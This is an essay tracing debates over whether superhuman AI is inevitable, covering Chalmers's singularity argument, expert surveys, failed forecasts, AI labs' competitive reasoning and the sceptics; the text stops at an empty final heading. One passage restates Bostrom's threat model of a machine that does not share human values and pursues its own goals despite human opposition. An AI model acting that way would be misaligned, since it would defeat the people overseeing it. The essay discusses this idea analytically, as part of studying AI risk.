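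In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a way of arguing that both believers and their opponents use. The argument starts with "if" a technology becomes possible and moves to a "then" that demands attention now, treating the possibility as a fact. One of his examples is research on ageing. It's reasonable to say that, if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

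*Against nanoethics*, a post about the paper on the blog Soft Machines, says this gives "a false impression of inevitability". Nordmann saw the same impression in a *Guardian* article headlined "There is no stop-button in the race of human re-engineering". He objected that until its last lines the article made technology look like a force of nature, when technology depends on what people choose to invest in and adopt. Sutton's advice to prepare for machine succession leaves out the same choice, because it makes sense only if people are going to build the successors.

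Growth curves make the "if" easy to overlook. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people communicate through a computer. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, it might match natural speech by 2020 if it kept rising at a similar rate. At eight bits a letter, speech takes roughly 7,000 bits a minute. The devices would reach that speed in about 2013 if their speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, but not until about 2740 if it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years.

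In 2023 two teams reported implants that let people who had lost their speech produce 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. So the workshop was too optimistic and Nordmann too dismissive. His doubt that a device could read thoughts was more justified, since these implants detect attempts to move the mouth.

He also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that it was at least as unwarranted to assume human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider that somebody might build it within 50 years. Nordmann compared this to creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof. But Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, which is a much smaller request than equal treatment, and 20 years later it looks like good advice.

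Nordmann also worried that people would waste ethical concern, which is scarce, on incredible futures. But unlikely futures sometimes deserve concern, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The philosopher Armin Grunwald proposed that speculation has a place as long as people make clear what knowledge it rests on. Nordmann's model was global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then asked what might slow it. Most of the debate over machine successors around 2000 had left out the second question.

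### What Kurzweil and Vinge said about their motives

Kurzweil makes little effort to avoid religious language. He calls his work a "spiritual quest", as Geraci notes, and has written of the need for a new religion. But in *The Singularity Is Near* he denied looking for a substitute for faith and said he had studied trends to time his inventions.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about him, he also traces his interest in future technology to the death of his father in 1970. He keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects an AI to use them to build a replica of his father that he can talk to. Both explanations may be true. Wanting his father back gives him a strong motive to believe that computers will keep improving, which is a reason to check his curves carefully, though it doesn't justify rejecting them.

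If such hopes generally motivated the forecasts, the predicted dates should tend to fall within the forecasters' lifetimes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and didn't find it.

Vinge had anticipated the comparison with religion in an afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with what he considered objective evidence for the singularity. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agreed that the singularity isn't itself a religion, but thought it compatible with religious views.

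### The religious reading since 2024

In his 2018 essay, Geraci wrote that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. He noted that Kurzweil was by then at Google, leading a team whose software suggested quick replies to emails, and thought this was a very long way from godlike machines. Such machines are still a long way off, but suggesting replies was a better start than it looked, since language models also work by predicting text and by 2026 were writing software and proving theorems.

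Geraci has since turned to how religion might help people recognise and welcome a machine with general intelligence, "should such sophisticated technology arise" (*Religion among Robots*, 2024). He treats the machine's arrival as conditional, as Nordmann wanted. Ali (2019) argues that Geraci's earlier work neglected race and colonialism.

Thelot's essay of February 2026 applies the comparison to people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. It describes their story as running from a flawed world through prophecy, suffering and mortal danger to a rescue by AI researchers and then a utopia. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, because one of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and a familiar plot would not be a reason for a government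 to ignore astronomers' warnings.

Scholars still find the resemblance to religion, but it isn't evidence that superhuman machines won't come. The parts of the forecast that most resemble religion do seem to be its weakest, though. Machines have improved enormously at intellectual work, while there has been much less progress toward restoring youth or moving minds into computers. Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, and it hasn't. Nobody has moved a mind into a computer either. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram isn't a working copy. Machines could still succeed humanity even if none of these promises came true.

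## 2009 to 2016: the claim restated as premises and probabilities

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, made one of the arguments that Bringsjord and his colleagues attributed to faith. He presented it at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and published it the next year. Chalmers suspected that academics had ignored the singularity because it sounded speculative. He wrote the argument out in steps, with no appeal to destiny, so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected.

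### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
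3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He judged intelligence only by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on whether Searle was right about understanding.

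Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The other, much like Moravec's, is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it deliberately. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument that intelligence may evolve so rarely that Earth is one of very few planets where it did. The inhabitants of such a planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there, so they can infer little from its success about how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers accepted that this weakened the argument and made the brain-simulation argument his main one.

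The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, because even a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Most programs and most learning systems can be improved, though, and he thinks at least one extendible method will turn up.

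The third premise restates Good's intelligence explosion as a chain of machines, each built by the one before. If the first machine more intelligent than its maker leads it by an amount δ, and every machine can build another that leads it by at least δ, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. It needn't go on forever to reach AI++. If AI++ means a hundredfold improvement and each machine is 10% better than its maker, 49 generations are enough.

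Good assumed, without saying so, that the gains don't fade. Chalmers states this assumption and calls it the proportionality thesis. It holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their brains presumably differed only slightly, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

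That comparison is weak support. It shows that a small difference in talent can matter a great deal when a discovery is within reach, but the next discovery may not be equally reachable for somebody 10% cleverer than Turing.

Chalmers also considers that there may be no single thing called intelligence. In that case, the explosion needs a narrower ability that improves itself, such as programming, and people will care about the explosion only if other abilities improve too. A machine could become vastly better at writing programs without becoming much better at winning a war or running a hospital. Chalmers expects enough abilities to improve together to make the explosion interesting, but he calls this an open question.

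### McDermott's objection

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counted four that were wholeheartedly in favour, about eleven that leaned that way and seven that were thoroughly sceptical. Only three of the seven sceptics had engaged with his premises in detail, including Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale.

McDermott objected that Good's explosion can level off if each improvement is exponentially smaller than the one before, since the series then approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it is more intelligent than its maker by at least δ.

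Chalmers was right about the definitions, but his reply only moves the problem to another premise. If gains shrink, at some point no machine qualifies as the next in the series, so the premise that there is always another one is false. McDermott could have made his objection by denying the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers considered the most crucial assumption.

McDermott's other objection was that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed only a small extension, from AI to AI+, after which the more intelligent machines would find new methods. His answer succeeds if they do, but that assumes the proportionality thesis again. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for that thesis and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses had examined it. Thorstad has since argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that neither Chalmers nor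 Bostrom adequately supports the growth they assume.

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley had offered Chalmers a good test case. If somebody trained a superteacher, who was better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, then by Good's reasoning there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubted it, since a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The thesis therefore probably fails in the one case people know well. A defender can reply that teachers are limited to human brains, while a machine can be given more hardware. That is a real difference, but the thesis still needs evidence of its own.

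Chalmers argued that even if machines could never be much cleverer than people, they could be much faster, and that one that did in a second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be nearly as formidable as AI++. But the Manhattan Project spent about 90% of its money on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium, work that thinking 160 million times faster would have done little to speed up.

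### What the defeaters change

Chalmers divides defeaters, the things that could stop the process, into two kinds. The first consists of disasters and shortages of resources, which stop people who want to continue. In the second, people or the machines themselves don't want to continue, or they prevent others from doing so, for instance by law or by force. He thinks the second kind is more likely to stop the process.

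With these exceptions, the argument is that people will be able to start the process leading to AI++, and that it will run its course unless something interferes. A human decision counts as interference, so the argument no longer implies that AI++ will come whatever anybody decides. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, another respondent, accordingly summarised the conclusion as likely but not quite inevitable.

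Even with its exception for defeaters, the argument makes a substantial claim about what people and machines could do. If human intelligence were already close to the maximum, for example, the argument would be wrong even without a defeater. Vinge had made the stronger claim that no decision to stop could hold, and Chalmers says that facts about AI can't settle that.

He did meet people who agreed with Vinge. At the US Military Academy at West Point, he asked cadets and staff whether their government might try to prevent AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This is decent evidence of how soldiers think about rivals, though they were answering a question and not making an actual decision.

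Chalmers also considers a point beyond which the outcome might be inevitable. If the first AI+ greatly valued creating still better machines, it might be impossible to stop, though other machines of the same ability might hold it back if they already existed. So even the version of the claim closest to inevitability depends on what people build first.

Writing the argument out this way also shows how quickly doubts add up. Suppose someone assigns the three premises probabilities of 90%, 90% and 80%, each assuming the ones before it, and gives a 70% chance that no defeater occurs. These figures are illustrative, not Chalmers's. Although this person considers every step likely, the resulting chance of AI++ is about 45%.

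### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defended a broader claim, without dates, which he called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively cease, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

He reasons that funding affects which capabilities arrive first, but not which eventually arrive. A neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. Reading the first human genome took an international project 13 years and cost about $3 billion. A single laboratory can now read one in about a day for under $1,000, so a small group no longer needs government support to do it.

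Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general carried on. The second is relinquishment, and he thought four things stood in its way if it was to hold humanity permanently near its present level:

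- Enough people would have to want it, against what looks like an inexorable process of invention.
- It would have to cover every country and every underground movement.
- It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- The means of enforcing it, such as worldwide surveillance or control of people's minds, mustn't themselves transform human life.

These difficulties are serious for anyone who wants superhuman machines never to exist, but they matter much less to someone who only wants to wait fifty years, because a conjecture without dates is compatible with any delay.

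Bostrom also distinguishes having a capability from using it, which weakens the conjecture as an argument for machine succession. Biologists announced the first cloned monkeys in 2018, and cloning a person is probably within reach, but nobody is known to have done it. That is consistent with the conjecture, which could also be true if people knew how to build a superhuman machine and didn't build one. Anyone arguing for succession therefore also has to show that somebody would build it.

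### *Superintelligence* and its dates

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about what would happen after somebody built a superhuman machine. He argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a machine far more intelligent than people wouldn't share their values unless its makers succeeded in giving it those values, and it might be powerful enough to achieve its own goals despite human opposition. Bostrom repeats the completion conjecture, but he also advises people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, which makes sense only if people can influence the order in which technologies arrive.

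Bostrom had pointed out in 2009 that an explosion happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. The book puts this as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In this formula, the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how strongly the machine resists improvement. If the machine does all the work itself, the effort is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and by the same amount each year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, growth slows. The formula helps show what people disagree about, but nobody has measured recalcitrance.

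For dates, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than growth curves, including a survey he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller. In 2009 he had given reasons to distrust Kurzweil's growth curves. They came from a selection of fast-moving fields, whereas the world economy, whose growth reflects every technology in proportion to its importance, had been doubling only about every twenty years.

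In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table gives the median answers, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
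| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

(These are the original figures. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the first group a response rate of 43% and repeats the combined dates for the most cited authors.)

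The respondents were much less sure about an intelligence explosion. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of such a machine, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited authors said 5% and 50%.

In the book, Bostrom wrote that these results supported only the weak conclusion that such machines had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. He also thought the respondents had assigned too little probability to dates after 2075.

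AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, has since surveyed far more people. In 2016 it surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2057, later than the 2035 to 2050 that AI Impacts found in earlier surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published in six venues. According to AI Impacts, 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The median date was 2047, compared with about 2060 a year earlier.

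AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the median answer in 2023 was 2116. The median was 2047 for the earlier question, which asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The two answers should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Anyone who quotes 2047 as what experts believe should also mention 2116.

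### Armstrong and Sotala on past forecasts

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined how reliable forecasts about AI were. They started with a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, found 95 that gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year.

More than a third of the 95 predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. Bostrom later suggested that this is because twenty years is close enough to get people's attention and far enough away to allow for breakthroughs nobody can describe yet. If forecasters were converging on a real date, the gap should have shrunk over the decades, but the 2023 survey's date of 2047 was still 24 years ahead.

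Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Sotala agreed that this had probably happened. The study is therefore little evidence on whether experts' predictions differ from other people's, though the clustering doesn't depend on that column.

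They had a better reason for doubting experts. People develop good judgement when they get quick, clear feedback, as chess players do, but someone who predicts human-level AI finds out whether they were right decades later or never.

The best-known forecasts can be set beside this finding. (Chalmers also lists one that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later marked as obsolete.)

| Forecast | Date given | Years ahead | Outcome by October 2026 |
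|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | 20 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | 35 | Didn't happen |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | About 30 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1976: a million-dollar machine equal to a human | About 1986 | 10 | Wrong |
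| Moravec, 1978: "truly smart machines" | 2010 | 32 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | 30 | Wrong on a plain reading |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: singularity | 2021 | 25 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap hardware matches the brain | 2020s | 22 to 31 | Right about speed, not memory |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a machine passes for human in conversation | 2029 | 24 | Open, but language models already pass some versions |
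| Kurzweil, 2005: singularity | 2045 | 40 | Open |

Every forecast that human-level or superhuman machines would arrive by a date now past has been wrong, and the prediction that came closest to being right was about hardware. Chalmers rightly thought that such a record should make people revise their beliefs.

But the list makes forecasters look worse than they were, because it includes only predictions whose dates have passed. Somebody who said in 1965 that the machines would arrive in 2040 can't have failed yet, and so doesn't appear. The 42% of computer scientists in the 1972 survey who expected to wait more than fifty years were right. The record is a good reason to distrust people who confidently predict a date in the near future, but it is very weak evidence about whether the machines will come at all.

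### Walsh against the explosion

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh predicts superhuman AI in thirty or forty years, close to the survey estimates, but rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. He thinks people may have to program much of this AI themselves, painfully.

Walsh first adapts an idea of Vinge's, that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. That is true, but Chalmers had already treated speed and intelligence as separate. Walsh then argues that human intelligence is not a natural tipping point, since it is one stretch of a spectrum that runs from the cockroach upwards. He overlooks why people chose the human level. Humans design the machines now, so a machine that reaches their level can join in the work. That may not be enough for an intelligence explosion, and Walsh is right that many accounts simply assume it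 is.

One of the strongest arguments, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech by 2016, but it was still people who improved the methods for training them. Chalmers had thought it likely that people would soon improve any learning algorithm that reached human level. Walsh saw no reason to expect this, because the performance of such algorithms often reaches a limit that no amount of tweaking can raise.

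This was a fair description of speech recognition. It is less accurate now that language models write much of the software used to develop their successors, though Walsh's distinction still partly applies while people choose the research directions.

Walsh shares McDermott's worry about diminishing returns. He also thinks intelligence may have limits, some physical and some that emerge in complex systems, though he has no evidence of where those limits are.

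Finally, Walsh raises the problem Lighthill called the combinatorial explosion, which even exponential gains in computing power can't always overcome. He concedes that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice. People face the same hard problems, and a machine doesn't have to solve them perfectly to outperform a person.

If Walsh is right, machines could still succeed humanity, only more slowly. But if progress is slow and people do the work at every stage, they have many more chances to stop than they would in a sudden intelligence explosion. His objections therefore weaken the case for inevitability more than his own forecast suggests.

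### Do the surveys repeat the prediction?

Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. The sceptics, too, are either strong or weak. Weak sceptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts, but they use different curves. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anybody can usefully predict technology that far ahead. In this scheme, people disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether progress will speed up or level off.

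The scheme shows well how much of the disagreement is about history rather than computers. Walsh is hard to classify under it because he agrees with the transformationalists that superhuman machines will arrive around mid-century but shares the sceptics' rejection of runaway growth.

Their most interesting criticism is of *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys instead. If the people he surveyed had got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil, the surveys repeated the old argument in a form that looked more scientific. Fisher and Severini point to the low response rate, and to the fact that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organisers. People who think the question silly are also less likely to answer it, and the invitation probably discouraged them further by announcing that Müller and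 Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence*. Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

If the respondents were all repeating one argument, their 170 answers provide little more evidence than one answer would. This is the strongest part of the criticism, and it would hold even if the repeated argument were correct.

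The choice of respondents seems to have biased the predicted date, perhaps by ten or fifteen years, but it didn't create the expectation that such machines would probably arrive this century. People from the conferences on general intelligence, presumably the keenest, gave the machines an even chance of arriving by 2040. The most cited authors gave 2050, and respondents to the 2016 survey, which drew on neither group's conferences, gave 2057.

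Fisher and Severini could reply that the idea had spread through the entire field. That may be true, but they offer no test. One test would be to ask respondents what they have read and compare the dates. Another would be to check whether the answers change with events. The median moved about 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT came out, which would be unexpected if respondents were just repeating Kurzweil. They may, however, have been overreacting to the news.

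Fisher and Severini also overstate Bostrom's confidence. They say he concluded that human-level machines are likely by mid-century, but he wrote of a fairly sizeable chance.

The survey's more important limitation for the claim of inevitability is that Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. A researcher who expected governments to ban the work in 2030 could have taken that as an instruction to ignore the ban, and still answered 2040.

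## 2014 to 2026: how belief in inevitability shaped decisions

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general intelligence. That August, Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He did not trust Google with general intelligence, and in December 2015 he helped to found a rival, OpenAI.

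### "If it's going to happen anyway"

The idea for the rival came from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He emailed Musk on 25 May 2015, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the message from the records of a later lawsuit. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". His argument then went:

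1. Almost certainly nobody can stop AI.
2. So somebody will build it.
3. It would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.
4. So we should consider a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit.

Altman at first claimed only a high probability, but he dropped the "almost" in his next sentence, which begins, "If it's going to happen anyway". He also left out the possibility of slowing the work down, although two months earlier he had written on his blog that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machines. In June he told Musk that a planned letter on regulation should wait until the new laboratory was running, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He expected more people to support the letter by then.

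Even if somebody is certain to build the machine, the fourth step doesn't follow. Suppose a careful newcomer has a one in five chance of being first, and the machine has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if the newcomer builds it and a 20% chance if anyone else does. By joining, the newcomer cuts the overall risk from 20% to 18%. But an extra competitor may make everybody hurry, and if hurrying raises each builder's risk by more than a ninth, the newcomer has made a disaster more likely.

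OpenAI did make other companies hurry. In February 2023, after Microsoft had added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The fear of a rival controlling the technology also arose among OpenAI's founders. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that he feared DeepMind's founder might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), but that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator himself. Altman had wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to one leading laboratory, and its founders and staff went on to start three more competitors: a group of staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023 after leaving OpenAI's board in 2018, and Sutskever started his own company in 2024.

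OpenAI's public statements were more careful than the email. In its launch announcement of December 2015, OpenAI said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, but took its arrival for granted by discussing what would matter "when it does". In its 2018 charter, the company promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. This promise, which presupposes that a company can leave a race, would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

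In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later released, Altman proposed another safeguard, bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he returned within days. No dangerous release was at stake, but a board that couldn't uphold Altman's dismissal would probably also have struggled to enforce an unpopular refusal to approve a release.

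### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's founders, led by Dario Amodei, had a reason for building large models that didn't depend on believing superhuman machines were inevitable. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that rapid progress was likely, while admitting there were good reasons for scepticism. It wanted frontier models, the most capable of their time, because it thought some safety research required them. Critics may still ask whether building such models makes the dangers under study more likely.

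In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic gave a competitive reason for developing powerful AI. It wrote that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. Anthropic called this a bet, and the "if" makes the claim conditional.

Its leaders have gone further under their own names. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), the co-founder Jack Clark recalls seeing the path to powerful AI "laid out ahead of us". Amodei wrote in April 2025 that the technology's progress was "inexorable", and that people couldn't stop the bus but could steer it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because if one company or all the democracies stopped, others would continue.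 He also thought the technology had "probably" been inevitable since the invention of the transistor.

Anthropic's own history gives him some support. It trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023, so Anthropic's restraint caused a delay of at most a few months. But OpenAI, which ended the delay, existed because Altman had made the same argument in 2015. The episode is good evidence of what happens when several organisations believe that somebody else will build the machine, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if they hadn't believed it.

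O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, his essay for the magazine Noema, thinks the warnings and the talk of destiny serve profit. He says that when technology leaders claim nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". Altman's first email is evidence against the simplest version of this view, because he made the argument privately, before he had a product to sell, and proposed a nonprofit. The evidence isn't conclusive, since he was writing to a billionaire whose support he wanted.

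### Dafoe's theory of competition

Altman didn't explain why somebody would always carry on. The political scientist Allan Dafoe published a theory in the same year that could have helped him. He called it military-economic adaptationism, and it works like this:

1. A new technology gives states, firms and other groups new options, which they can take or ignore.
2. One group uses the technology in a way that makes it richer or stronger.
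3. The others copy that group, or they lose resources to it.
4. Over time, the groups that refuse shrink or disappear.
5. Eventually nearly every surviving group uses the technology in that way, even if none of them wanted this outcome.

In a 2025 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed with an old objection to determinism, that technology merely opens a door. But he added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

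Dafoe's theory improves on the older evolutionary argument, in which people select the machines. In his theory, competition selects among groups of people, and a group that stops developing a technology removes only itself from the competition. Japan's rulers, for example, let gunmaking dwindle for two centuries while the country was largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan was conscripting a modern army.

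Dafoe didn't think this happens everywhere. He expected the effect to be strongest over long periods and large areas, where rivalry is fierce and the technology greatly affects power. The Amish in America refuse cars and mains electricity, yet their numbers double about every twenty years. They can live this way because the United States protects them from anyone who might take their land.

The size of the advantage matters too. If one of ten countries with equal economies, all growing by 2% a year, adopts a technology that raises its growth to 5%, its share of their total output rises from a tenth to about a third in fifty years. The other nine have decades to copy it, bargain with it or form an alliance. If the technology raises growth to 30% instead, the adopter has more than half of the total output within ten years. People who expect AI to leave every country no choice usually expect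 something like the second case, which no economy has yet experienced.

Several things could weaken Dafoe's conditions for AI:

- **The winner has to benefit.** A machine that its owner can't control doesn't make the owner stronger, which is why a high enough risk turned Vinge's race into a game where both sides could prefer restraint.
- **Competition has to be free.** Firms compete under laws that governments can change, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted chip exports to China. It did so to stay ahead, but the same controls could enforce a limit.
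- **Somebody has to lose.** No firm in 2015 had lost to a rival's superhuman machine. Altman and Musk were responding to a defeat they expected, and expectations can change much faster than selection works.

The last of these points means that Dafoe's mechanism can't by itself explain the race so far. People entered it because they believed in something like his theory. But AI companies now earn money from each improvement, so competition no longer depends only on a distant prize. Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has defended talking about such pressures openly. He argues that campaigners with a naive idea of what they can change will work where these pressures cancel out their efforts and neglect places where they could have a lasting effect.

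### Three sceptics of 2017

In 2017, while these companies were preparing for superhuman machines, three well-known technologists each published reasons to doubt that anyone would build them soon, or in the form forecasters described.

Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, who had spoken at the Stanford symposium in 2000, was an unusual sceptic because he thought the broad direction of technology was fixed. His previous book was called *The Inevitable*, but in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. He also argued that thinking alone doesn't produce discoveries, since experiments take time.

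Kelly was right that abilities would develop unevenly. In 2026 the systems that solve research-level mathematics problems still can't run a household. But his objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. One athlete can beat another in all ten decathlon events even if there is no single measure of athleticism.

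François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools, so a cleverer brain wouldn't get far by itself. He added that science already improves its own methods but advances at a steady pace because problems get harder.

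In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and built a test called ARC, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Language models did very badly at first. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 98% of the original kind of puzzle for 52 cents each, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In March 2026 the foundation released a third version, made up of games without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the best AI system scored about 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. Chollet's tests identify real weaknesses, but developers are overcoming them faster each time.

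His argument about the explosion has held up better. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Epoch's index of AI ability showed no matching acceleration, though any dramatic speedup from machines doing research might take longer to appear.

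Rodney Brooks, who had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, listed common mistakes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. One is to infer general competence from a single performance. A person who can label a photograph "people playing frisbee" can also tell you whether a frisbee is edible, but the 2017 program that produced that label couldn't. Another is to forget how slowly businesses adopt new technology.

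Early in 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, including that nobody would build a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and so far nobody has. His photograph example is out of date, because current models easily answer the question about the frisbee. He still has a point about adoption. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, McKinsey found that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

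### Mechanize against Grace

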